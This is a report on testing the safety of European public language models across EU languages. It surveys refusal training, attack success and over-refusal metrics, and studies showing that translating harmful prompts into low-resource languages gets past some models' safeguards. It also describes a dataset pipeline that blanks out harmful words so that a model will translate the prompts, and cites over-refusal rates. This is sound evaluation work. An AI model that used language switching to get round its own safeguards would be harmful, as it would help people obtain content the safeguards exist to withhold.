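# Safety evaluation of public European language models across Europe's languages

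## Public European models, their languages, and what a safety test measures

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers can then train it further to answer questions, translate or summarise. American and Chinese companies make most of the well-known models, but in the last few years European universities, supercomputing centres and public bodies have released their own. In this report, public European models are language models built mainly with public money or on public supercomputers in Europe and then released openly. Their main attraction is the range of languages they cover. Most cover all 24 official languages of the European Union, and some also cover Catalan, Galician or Basque.

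Safety evaluation, in the narrow sense used here, checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or with harassing a minority. A tester sends the model a fixed list of these requests, reads the answers and counts the failures. The count can change with the language, because a model that refuses a request in English may not refuse it in Latvian. A model advertised as supporting 24 languages therefore needs a test in each, but most test material exists only in English.

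### The models

In the table, a model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A base model has been trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests and, usually, to refuse some of them.

| Model | Builder | Main public support | Parameters | Languages | Release | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | OpenGPT-X, led by Fraunhofer institutes | German federal government | 7 billion | 24 official | November 2024 | Instruction-tuned |
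| Salamandra | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Spanish and Catalan governments | 2, 7 and 40 billion | 35 European | 2024–2025 | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss public funds and supercomputer | 8 and 70 billion | Over 1,000 | September 2025 | Base and instruction-tuned |
| EuroLLM-22B | Universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris, with companies | Horizon Europe | 22.6 billion | 24 official, 11 others | December 2025 | Base and instruction-tuned |
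| EU Institutional LLM | European Commission, DG Translation | Commission and EU supercomputers | About 47 billion | 24 official | July 2026 | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM, 20 partners | Digital Europe Programme | 9.1 billion | 35 or 36 | 2026 | Base only |
| EUROPA | Consortium led by Domyn | EU supercomputers | Over 400 billion | 24 official | Planned for June 2027 | None yet |

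Research groups built most of these models from scratch. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on that model, lists 11 additional languages, including Catalan and Galician but not Basque. Salamandra, from Barcelona, covers all three. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* entry gives the model's release date as December 2025 and its funder as Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Teuken-7B, developed by the OpenGPT-X project, covers only the 24 official EU languages. The Decoder's *EU project releases 7B model that speaks 24 European languages* reports that non-English European languages supplied about half of its training data, an unusually large share. The Decoder describes OpenGPT-X as an EU project, but Germany's economics ministry funded it.

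The Commission's translation department, DG Translation, took a shorter route by starting from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model by the French company Mistral AI. It continued the training on Euramis, the EU institutions' archive of professionally translated texts. *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*, the project's entry at EuroHPC JU, records 50,000 node hours on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. EuroHPC is the joint undertaking behind Europe's shared supercomputers. The model already powers the Commission's document summariser, according to the translation trade publication Slator (2026). The licence permits reuse and modification, but only legal entities based in the EU can get access, which presumably excludes laboratories in London or Zurich that want to test the model.

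OpenEuroLLM is the broadest collaboration. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) names Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague as coordinator and the company AMD Silo AI as co-lead. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the project's budget at €37.4 million, and Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* reports that most of it is grant money. The project's first official model is Prelude 9B. About 80% of its roughly 10 trillion training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) were English, mathematics and code, and the other languages shared the remaining fifth. The release announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, gives the number of languages as 35, whereas the model card OpenEuroLLM published during training gives 36, under 41 language codes.

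EUROPA differs from the other models in its scale and in being led by a company. European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that Domyn, an Italian firm, would lead development of an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on a Financial Times interview with Domyn's chief executive, reports that training has begun and that the company plans to present the model in June. 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, puts the model's size at about 500 billion parameters and names two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, as partners. Both institutes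 also worked on Teuken. Once on the market, EUROPA will come under the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

Apertus comes from Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and its developers aimed to cover languages from around the world, including Swiss German and Romansh. But they trained it on a public supercomputer and released it openly, and the EuroLLM-22B team uses it as a European point of comparison.

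The list could also include Amalia, a national model that Portugal launched on 1 July 2026 with €5.5 million of EU recovery funds, according to CNA's *Portugal launches first open-source AI model, joining Europe's sovereignty push*. It could also include TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter base model for 19 focus languages, which the Latvian company Tilde released with European Commission funding.

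### How a base model learns to refuse

Pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive stage, gives a model its knowledge and fluency. It adjusts the model's parameters over trillions of tokens so that each next token becomes more probable. This process does not teach the model that a question calls for an answer. The resulting base model may answer a question, add more questions in the same style, or continue as if writing a forum thread.

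The next step is instruction tuning, in which developers continue the training on pairs of requests and good answers. In the usual method, supervised fine-tuning, the model receives both the request and the answer, but the training adjusts it only towards producing the answer. Safety training uses the same method with pairs of harmful requests and refusals. Many developers then have human raters or another model compare two answers to the same request, and train the model towards the preferred one. After enough examples, the model also refuses harmful requests that were not in its training data. It generalises from the examples rather than consulting a list of forbidden topics, so the language of the examples matters.

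EuroLLM-22B's developers describe supervised fine-tuning with no separate safety stage. They gathered public instruction datasets, generated new answers with several open models, and kept the answer that a scoring model rated highest. Of the resulting set of about 10.6 million examples, 60% are in English, 20% are code, mathematics and science, and 20% are in the other 34 languages combined. One of their sources, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 mixture, contains refusals of harmful requests, so the model has probably learned some refusal from it. The benchmarks in the report's evaluation section cover instruction following, general knowledge, science, coding and translation, but none measures refusal.

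Prelude has had no such training. According to the announcement, it "has no refusal behaviour or conversational ability", and OpenEuroLLM advises against using it as a chatbot without further fine-tuning and safety work. TildeOpen has had no such training either. A base model's responses to harmful prompts reflect its training text and how the prompt happened to steer the continuation, so they are a poor guide to how a chatbot built on the model would behave.

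OpenEuroLLM promised an instruction-tuned version of Prelude within weeks of the release, but it is still pending, and the announcement's download list marks it as work in progress. The closest substitute is an experimental checkpoint on a personal account. *OELLM 9B 256K SFT* (birgermoell) describes it as the first supervised stage of an OpenEuroLLM post-training experiment. A safety score for that checkpoint would not carry over to the official model, because later training may change the model's refusals considerably. Testers therefore have no suitable OpenEuroLLM model to test in Estonian or Irish yet.

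### What the test counts

Suppose a tester writes 200 prompts in Latvian, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The harmless ones should be prompts that a model might mistake for harmful, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, because no model would refuse an obviously harmless question.

The model gives a harmful answer to 12 of the 100 harmful prompts, so its attack success rate is 12%. A lower rate is safer. It also refuses 9 of the 100 harmless prompts, so its over-refusal rate is 9%. The two rates need to be read together because a model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless, with an over-refusal rate of 100%.

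Of the remaining 88 answers to harmful prompts, perhaps 70 are clear refusals, while in the other 18 the model misunderstood the question or produced muddled Latvian. The attack success rate treats all 88 alike. A low rate in a language that a model handles badly can therefore come from incompetence, and it may rise once the model improves. Testers can also record language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the prompt. If 170 of the 200 answers are in Latvian and 30 in English, consistency is 85%.

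The 12% rate above is for plain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training. If the tester rewords the same 100 harmful requests as jailbreaks and the model gives 31 harmful answers, the attack success rate is 31%. Both rates are correct for this model, so a published rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the prompts were plain requests or jailbreaks.

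Someone has to label the 300 Latvian answers, and a test of the same size in all 24 official languages would produce 7,200. Most researchers use an automatic judge, a language model or classifier that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The judge also makes mistakes. If it labels 4 of the 12 harmful answers as safe and one refusal as unsafe, the tester will report an attack success rate of 9% instead of the 12% a careful Latvian reader would have found.

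### Official languages, regional languages and the supply of text

The EU publishes its legislation in its 24 official languages. Regional languages here are other languages spoken in member states, such as Catalan and Basque, which are co-official in parts of Spain. Official EU status is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Catalan has many times more speakers than Maltese and far more text on the web, but a promise to cover "all 24 languages" includes Maltese and not Catalan. OpenEuroLLM claims wider coverage for Prelude, spanning all official and co-official EU languages.

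A language's resource level describes how much text is available in it. The usual yardstick is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take much of their training data. Here a language with over 1% of the archive counts as high-resource, one with 0.1 to 1% as medium and one with less than 0.1% as low. The European Commission gives 0.09% for Latvian, 0.07% for Irish and 0.03% for Maltese, so all three are low-resource. The 12 least-represented official EU languages, including these three, together make up 2.4% of the archive. The other nine average about 0.25% each, which is in the medium band.

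These bands are a convention, and Latvian falls just below a cut-off. Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. The EuroLLM-22B team, for example, calls only German, Spanish, French and Italian "high-resource" when describing how it collected non-English web text.

A language's resource level also describes how much of its text is on the web, not how much a particular model was trained on. DG Translation gave each low-resource language at least 1 billion tokens, whatever its share of Common Crawl, and Teuken's developers raised the non-English share of their training data to about half. Two models can therefore have been trained on very different amounts of Irish. Safety examples are a separate kind of data, so a model may write good Maltese but have seen hardly any refusals in it.

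### The shortage of tests outside English

In their review *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 (78%) were in English only. New datasets have appeared since, so the proportion has probably changed, but the review is still a useful baseline.

European institutions have done more to test models' knowledge than their safety. The OpenGPT-X team set up a leaderboard that compares models across European languages. After releasing its model, DG Translation introduced EU MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with more than 1,000 questions in 16 official languages so far. Professional translators and translation students translated the test without starting from machine output and revised one another's work. Prelude's developers report multilingual benchmark results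 and in-depth evaluations for German, Norwegian and Finnish. A model can do well on all of these tests and still answer every harmful request, since the questions are about facts, reading and grammar.

At least one project, OpenEuroLLM, aims to address this gap. *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists among the project's goals increasing the number of evaluation results in all official EU languages "and beyond, including AI safety".

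## Choosing which languages to test: where safeguards have been found weaker

If a team cannot properly test all 24 official languages, it makes sense to test those in which the model is most likely to fail. The languages with the least text are still a reasonable first guess, and for several years researchers expected models to fail most in them. But measurements since 2024 support this expectation for only some models, and a few of the worst failures were in English and Italian.

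### The 2023 result for GPT-4

The expectation that safeguards will be weaker in some languages comes in large part from one experiment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into twelve other languages, gave them to the model and translated its answers back into English. Human annotators labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. The attack success rate was just under 1% in English and 0.6% in Italian, but 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu.

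The paper's headline figure, 79%, is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). That is the relevant number for an attacker who can switch languages after each refusal. The equivalent figures were 22% for four mid-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones. A tester who wants to compare languages needs the rate for each one.

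Hmong and Guarani had lower rates, at 29% and 16%, but about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers in each language were unclear. The model often named the language or translated the prompt instead of answering it. The lower rates probably reflect poor comprehension more than reliable refusal.

Only two of the languages, English and Italian, are official in the EU. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the researchers told the company about the problem before they published. The result no longer describes GPT-4, but it established that refusals learned mainly in English may not carry over to another language the model can write. The same gap still appears in small open models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used plain translations of 385 prompts from the same English collection to test Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate averaged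 about 8% across five high-resource languages and was 98% in Scottish Gaelic, though the study counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success.

### Five models in all 24 official languages

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested models' safeguards in the EU's official languages. They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless but suspicious-looking ones from OR-Bench, an English test set, and translated them with Google Translate into the other 23 official languages. They sent all of them to five leading models of mid-2024 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the answers into accepted, rejected and unclear. Running the models cost about $135.

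For each model they then fitted a logistic regression, which here relates the odds of a harmful answer to the language's share of Common Crawl:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s)

In this formula, p is the probability of a harmful answer and s is the language's share in percent. The odds, p / (1 − p), are the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of any other answer. A negative slope β₁ means that harmful answers become more likely as the share shrinks. The slopes and p-values in the table come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from its coefficients.

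| Model | Slope β₁ | Adjusted p-value | Fitted attack success rate at a 1% share | Change in odds for a hundredfold smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | 7.4% | × 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 | 6.2% | × 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.66 | 1.0% | × 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.66 | 1.3% | × 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.66 | 4.4% | × 0.8 |

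The figure of 2.4 for Mistral Large 2 comes from the slope of −0.19. A hundredfold smaller share changes ln(s) by −4.6, so the odds rise by a factor of e^(−0.19 × −4.6), or about 2.4. Swedish and Irish are almost a hundredfold apart in the paper's data, at 0.68% and 0.0069% of Common Crawl. The fitted rates for Mistral Large 2 are 7.9% in Swedish and 17% in Irish, so the rate itself slightly more than doubles.

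All this assumes that the paper's "log" means the natural logarithm, which is almost certainly right. The paper also fits a straight line to the same data, and with a natural logarithm the two fits for Mistral Large 2 agree on an average rate of about 8.7%. With a base-10 logarithm they disagree, and the factor would be only about 1.5.

The regression found no reliable relationship for the other three models. Llama's slope is slightly in the opposite direction. The slopes for Claude and Gemini are in the expected direction, but these models gave too few harmful answers (about 26 out of 2,400 for Claude) to confirm or rule out a slope of that size. Both also refused most of the harmless prompts, about 71% for Claude and 89% for Gemini at a 1% share, which leaves them little room to do worse in Maltese. Over-refusal showed no reliable relationship with resource level in any of the five models.

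The two significant slopes mostly compare English with Irish and Maltese. On a logarithmic scale these three languages lie far from all the others, and they account for about two-thirds of the variation in the predictor. The slopes are therefore weak evidence about whether a model does worse in Slovak than in Danish. The paper's share for Irish is also only a tenth of the European Commission's figure of 0.07%, and a different share would give a different slope.

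Translation errors add another uncertainty. In a larger Latvian set of 256 prompts, the researchers read the 19 that GPT-4o had answered and found that translation had made two of them harmless. Such errors inflate the attack success rate and are probably most common in the languages that translation software handles worst.

### What model size explains and what resource level does not

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, released RefusEU, a newer test set that covers 12 official languages and gives rates for individual languages. Its test part has 1,400 harmful prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 categories of harm. A language model wrote the prompts directly in each language, in deliberately hostile wording, so the rates are not comparable with those for plain requests. The prompts also differ between languages,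 so some of the gaps in rates may come from the prompts.

RefusEU was built mainly for training experiments on strengthening safeguards in languages where they are weak, but the test was also run on existing models. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the Common Crawl shares that Kanepajs and colleagues used.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo | gpt-oss-20b |
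|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| German | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 4.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 35.7 | 0.2 |
| French | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 21.7 | 1.9 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 26.2 | 1.3 |
| Portuguese | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| Polish | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 35.6 | 0.1 |
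| Czech | 1.0 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 36.4 | 1.5 |
| Slovak | 0.40 | 12.2 | 2.4 | 16.4 | 3.7 | 37.6 | 1.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.161 | 33.7 | 7.4 | 23.4 | 5.1 | 42.5 | 1.4 |
| Lithuanian | 0.155 | 15.4 | 4.9 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 28.1 | 1.0 |
| Latvian | 0.09 | 34.6 | 5.6 | 20.7 | 4.4 | 31.7 | 1.6 |

The Llama columns come from the paper's main results and the others from its appendix, which also lists results for the Llama models, but with different numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the appendix gives 13.2% in Polish instead of 2.3%, and 29.5% in Slovenian instead of 33.7%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Slovenian and Latvian are among the model's weak languages in both sets of figures, but it is unclear whether Polish is.

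Within a model family, the larger model is much safer in some languages but not in all. Llama-3.1-8B averages 18.5% over the six languages from Polish down to Latvian, while the 70B model averages 4.4%. The two hardly differ on the six western European languages, at 2.0% and 1.6%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern between its 7B and 14B versions. A plausible explanation is that a larger model represents a Slovenian request more like the English requests it learned to refuse, but the experiment did not test this. In English, the 70B Llama did worse than the 8B, at 3.3% against 0.6%.

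Size explains much less of the difference between model families. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and Mistral-Nemo are both mid-sized, but the first model's rate never exceeds 2% and the second's never falls below 11%. Krasnodębska and colleagues attribute the low rates of gpt-oss-20b to more thorough safety training. It also answered mostly in English, with language consistency below 24% in every other language, so it would not serve a Lithuanian user well, even though it would be safe.

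Resource level also leaves much of the difference between languages unexplained. Slovenian and Lithuanian have almost identical shares of Common Crawl, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Slovenian, while Qwen2.5-7B was about equally weak in both. The smaller Llama did no better in Czech than in Slovak, although Czech has two and a half times as much text. Mistral-Nemo did worse in English than in Latvian.

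Teuken, the smaller Apertus and Prelude are all close in size to Llama-3.1-8B, so the 8B model's results are a more relevant warning for them than the 70B model's. These results are still only a warning, because direct tests are needed to show how much the extra non-English training text in a model such as Teuken helps it refuse harmful requests.

### Failures in English and in other large languages

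Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million answers from commercial models in ten languages. They tested most models at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. English had the highest rate of harmful answers in 22 of these, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of the Chinese model DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were closer to the 2023 result and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

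Failure to understand the prompts explains little of Grok's safer results in low-resource languages such as Bengali. It accounted for about 2% of Grok's safe answers in those languages, and after correction English was still six to nine percentage points worse than each of them. The reversal also appeared on a second set of prompts, in 22 of 53 configurations. Italian was the only official EU language in the main test besides English, so the study does not show how Grok behaves in others, such as Estonian. It does suggest that the pattern depends on how a developer trained its models, and that no fixed ranking of languages will suit every model.

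European evidence points in a similar direction. Every model tested on *Schützen* (2026), a set of about 8,000 prompts in Bulgarian and German, gave safe answers to more than 95% of them, although the researchers had expected weaker safeguards in Bulgarian. Models did somewhat better in German than in Bulgarian, and most did noticeably worse on prompts about matters specific to one of the countries. Scores so close to 100% may mean that the prompts were easy, and the researchers suggest adding harder ones. They attribute the small gap between the languages to refusals carrying over well when a culture shares its safety norms with the English-speaking world. If this is right, safeguards should hold up better in much of Europe than in Zulu or Javanese.

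A model can also score well overall in a widely spoken language and still have a serious weakness in one kind of harm. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested 39 models with M-ALERT, a set of 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, sorted into 32 categories. Llama-3-8B gave safe answers to 95.5% of the Italian prompts, about two points below its English score. But on tax crime it was safe 68% of the time in Italian, compared with 93% in German, 97% in Spanish and 99% in French. (The paper's abstract attributes this result to Llama 3.2, but its results table lists it under Llama-3-8B.) A faulty translation or a faulty judge is an unlikely cause, because three other models gave safe answers to at least 98% of the same Italian tax-crime prompts, graded by the same automatic judge.

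Safeguards can be weaker in English too. On propaganda, Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 55% of English prompts and 98% of Spanish ones. For Mistral Small, the figures were 46% and 91%. A tester who treated English as the safe baseline for that category would mistake weak English safeguards for unusually strong Spanish ones.

A test with only 20 or 30 prompts per language would not have found either gap. So the big languages still need full coverage of every category of harm, even though they look safe on average.

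### Chemical, biological and cyber risks

Most of the tests so far concern everyday harms such as fraud, hate and self-harm. The reasons for testing in several languages are somewhat different for serious cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, set out these reasons in July in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

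Its first reason is that people who want to cause such harm do not all work in English, and a model may behave differently in the languages they use. The second is that some of the relevant technical literature exists mainly in other languages, so testing a model only in English may underestimate what it can do. The third is that local conditions change how dangerous an answer is. If a country has weak controls on access to biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help.

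For these reasons, the Forum wants evaluators to measure uplift, meaning how much further a user gets with the model than without it, rather than count refusals. Measuring uplift requires a separate baseline for each language, since a web search in Greek finds different things from one in English. It also requires people who know both the language and the science, and they are scarce.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief is a statement of good practice and contains no new measurements. It cites Zhang and colleagues, among others, for its claim that safeguards can weaken outside English, although a third of the configurations in that study were at their worst in English. The brief notes that researchers do not yet know whether failures outside English come from the model itself or from the filters that companies place around it, and it recommends testing the two separately. For public European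 models, testing the model itself matters most, because anyone can download them and run them without filters.

A 9-billion-parameter model probably offers an expert little that a search engine does not, so the far larger EUROPA will be a stronger candidate for uplift tests in several languages.

### A rule for choosing languages

The Forum's criteria for coverage include the number of speakers, language family, script, resource level and the likelihood that attackers will exploit a weak language. The Forum proposes full tests for a few priority languages, basic tests for others and a safety floor for low-resource ones. For Europe's official languages, the evidence above supports a fairly simple version of this approach.

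We suggest starting with English, because some models' safeguards are weakest there and comparisons with other languages need it as a baseline. We suggest then adding the language with the least text from each language family, followed by the languages that most of the model's users will speak. This rule gives 14 official languages if we use first-language speakers in the EU as a stand-in for users and the shares in Kanepajs and colleagues' data.

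| Reason for inclusion | Languages |
|---|---|
| Baseline | English |
| Least text in its family | Danish (Germanic), Romanian (Romance), Slovenian (Slavic), Latvian (Baltic), Estonian (Uralic), Greek, Irish (Celtic), Maltese (Semitic) |
| Most first-language speakers in the EU | German, French, Italian, Spanish, Polish |

The second row contains all three low-resource official languages, and the third covers about two-thirds of the EU's population by first language. A developer with a narrower audience should change the third row, for instance to include Portuguese for Amalia.

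RefusEU allows a partial check of the family rule. It tested seven existing models, the six in the table and Mistral Small. Slovenian had the highest attack success rate of the four Slavic languages in six of the seven models, and Latvian had a higher rate than Lithuanian, also in six. The rule works less well for the Romance languages. RefusEU doesn't cover Romanian, which the rule selects. Portuguese had the least text of the four Romance languages it does cover, but Italian had the highest attack success rate in four of the seven models. RefusEU also has no Uralic language, no Greek, no Irish and no Maltese, so the rule is only a guess for half of the families.

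Languages with more users should be tested more thoroughly, but having few users is a poor reason to leave a language out. Latvian, Irish and Maltese together have about 2.2 million first-language speakers in the EU, roughly 0.5% of the total. An attacker who speaks none of them can still use translation software to write prompts and read the replies. For this reason Kanepajs and colleagues recommend that developers of the most powerful models report the models' performance in the 24 official EU languages but their resistance to jailbreaks in all languages. The Forum also wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages than ordinary tests.

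A cheap automated pass over all 24 languages can serve as the minimum safety check, given how little Kanepajs and colleagues spent on testing five models. Native speakers' time should then go to the 14. If a language outside the 14 looks bad in the first pass, it should replace one of the 14 that looks fine. The number of prompts each language needs depends on the smallest difference the tester wants to detect.

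There is much less evidence for regional languages. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes safety tests in English, Spanish and Catalan, which it calls the model's main languages. Salamandra also supports Galician and Basque, but published refusal rates for either are hard to find. Among European regional languages, Scottish Gaelic has the clearest numbers, and they are alarming, but it is spoken outside the EU and the models tested were not built for it. Because it is closely related to Irish, the result is one more reason to include Irish.

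In RefusEU's training experiments, safety carried over better between closely related languages, such as Portuguese and Spanish. Galician is close to both, which gives it some protection. Basque has no known living relatives, so a tester who can include only one regional language should probably choose Basque.

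## Writing test prompts in each language

A tester who needs a few hundred prompts each in Latvian and Maltese, some harmful and some harmless, can translate an English set, have a language model write prompts directly in each language, or ask native speakers to write them. These options differ greatly in cost, and each introduces different errors into the attack success rate.

### Three ways to get a test set

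Machine translation is the cheapest way to write the prompts. Kanepajs and colleagues estimate that the computing for their whole project cost less than $200. Translation also gives every language the same requests, so a difference between scores in two languages should come from the model rather than the prompts. Professional translators, whom DG Translation used for its EU MMLU question set, would make fewer mistakes but cost far more.

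A capable chatbot could also translate the prompts, but *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) explains that a model with strong safety training is likely to refuse to translate a harmful prompt or adapt it to another culture. Such a model can also refuse to write harmful prompts from scratch. RefusEU's developers still had a model write their prompts from scratch, which avoids translation errors but means that the requests differ between languages.

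Native speakers know which groups, scandals and slurs matter locally. Kanepajs and colleagues cite work by Cohere For AI, a research lab, in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the rate of successful attacks by more than half. The lab used those prompts to make a model safer, but a set of that size would also make a respectable test. If writing a prompt and having a second person check it takes ten minutes, which is a guess, 900 prompts take 150 hours. All 24 official EU languages would take 3,600 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. At €50 an hour, that would cost €180,000, about half a percent of OpenEuroLLM's budget, so finding qualified people in every language is probably harder than paying them.

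| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation from English | Under $200 in computing for one five-model study | All official languages | Some prompts change meaning, and the people and places stay those of the English original |
| A language model writes in the language | Computing time and checking | Languages the model writes well (12 in RefusEU) | Requests differ between languages |
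| Native speakers write | Perhaps 150 hours per language for 900 prompts | Usually a handful of languages | Small sets, and few qualified writers in small languages |

### How translation changes a score

In the Latvian check by Kanepajs and colleagues, a native speaker found two prompts that translation had made harmless. These prompts show how a translation error can be recorded as a safety failure. One English original was about exploiting marginalised groups in business. The Latvian version was about how a business could benefit from those groups' strengths, and GPT-4o replied with advice on hiring a diverse workforce.

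The automatic judge still counted this as a successful attack. Its instructions were to mark an answer as accepted if it stayed on topic and answered the prompt, and did not include a check for harm. Removing the two prompts from the count of successes lowers the Latvian rate from 7.4% (19 of 256) to 6.6% (17 of 256).

That is a small correction, but with only 19 prompts, the true share of spoiled prompts among the answered ones could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to a third. The error also matters more when a model is otherwise safe. The main test used 100 prompts per language, so every spoiled prompt that a model answers adds one percentage point to its attack success rate in that language. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate was around 1%, one such prompt could double it. Kanepajs and colleagues warn that translation problems could invalidate borderline results.

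These errors also affect the scores for every language except English, whose prompts need no translation. A test built on machine translation will therefore tend to exaggerate how much weaker a model's safeguards are outside English.

However, reading only the answered prompts can lower the attack success rate but never raise it. Translation can also garble a harmful request so badly that the model does not understand it and the judge labels the answer unclear, even though a correct translation might have drawn a harmful answer. Nobody reported reading the other 237 Latvian prompts, so the check does not show how often this happened. A fairer check would include a random sample of the prompts that the model refused or misunderstood.

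Even a perfect translation keeps the content of the English original. A Latvian who wants to stir up hatred is likely to pick a target in Latvia, and a prompt translated from an American test set will not mention one. Kanepajs and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and add that no native speakers helped to write or validate the prompts.

### How MSafeTemp builds its prompts

In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues released MSafeTemp, a dataset designed to combine the low cost and broad coverage of translation with local content. The three researchers work at ETH Zurich and helped build Apertus 1.5, a newer version of the Swiss model.

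The dataset has two parts, or tracks. The evaluation track starts from 200 plain harmful requests in HarmBench, an English safety test. The training track starts from 2,500 harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, an English collection for training safety filters. All but ten of these are jailbreaks, so the two tracks measure different things. The researchers hold back 500 of the 2,500 for testing, together with everything derived from them. Each original then goes through the same steps:

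1. *Remove the harmful words.* Google's Gemma 4 31B finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces each with a labelled blank, such as "illicit substance". In a prompt about bullying at school, for example, the group, the activity and the victim all become blanks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b acts as judge and checks that the remaining frame makes sense by itself and stays faithful to the original.
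2. *Translate the frame.* The frame no longer contains the harmful details, so Gemma has less reason to refuse. The labels on the blanks stay in English. If the judge finds a fault, Gemma repairs only the flagged words, in at most three rounds. It also writes two paraphrases, which gives three frames per request in each language.
3. *Fill the blanks with generic harmful content.* Gemma writes five versions of each frame, or up to 15 per request and language. It writes out the whole prompt each time, because dropping a word into a fixed sentence would break the case endings of languages such as Latvian.
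4. *Fill some of the blanks with local content.* Almost every language has a "cultural card", a list of local groups, organisations, events and institutions. A judge decides whether an entry fits a given frame. In the evaluation track, only 27% of frames passed this test.
5. *Make a harmless twin.* Gemma fills the same blanks with innocent content, for instance a prop knife in place of a real weapon. The judge separates twins that a model can safely answer in full from those that call for a careful partial answer. Only the former count towards over-refusal.
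6. *Check the result.* The judge assesses whether each finished prompt is still harmful (or harmless, for a twin), whether the language is right, and whether the prompt is coherent.

The judge rejected about 1% of the generic harmful prompts but 39% of the candidate harmless twins in the evaluation track. About three-quarters of the rejected twins were still unsafe. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are hard to write, and a model can easily leave some of the harm in.

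Earlier versions of the judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in their reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. The researchers now ask the judge a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion and combine the answers in code. They also tried a separate grammar check but dropped it because, in a German audit, it mostly raised false alarms and sometimes introduced new errors. The quality of the Maltese grammar therefore depends largely on Gemma.

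The evaluation track contains 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including all 24 official EU languages as well as Basque, Catalan and Galician. The Portuguese is Brazilian, so it is a poor fit for a model such as Portugal's Amalia. Each language has about 2,900 generic harmful prompts, but all of them derive from the same 200 requests, so they amount to far fewer than 2,900 independent tests. The training track has 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages, but it leaves out Irish, Maltese, Basque, Catalan and Galician.

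### What native speakers thought of the prompts

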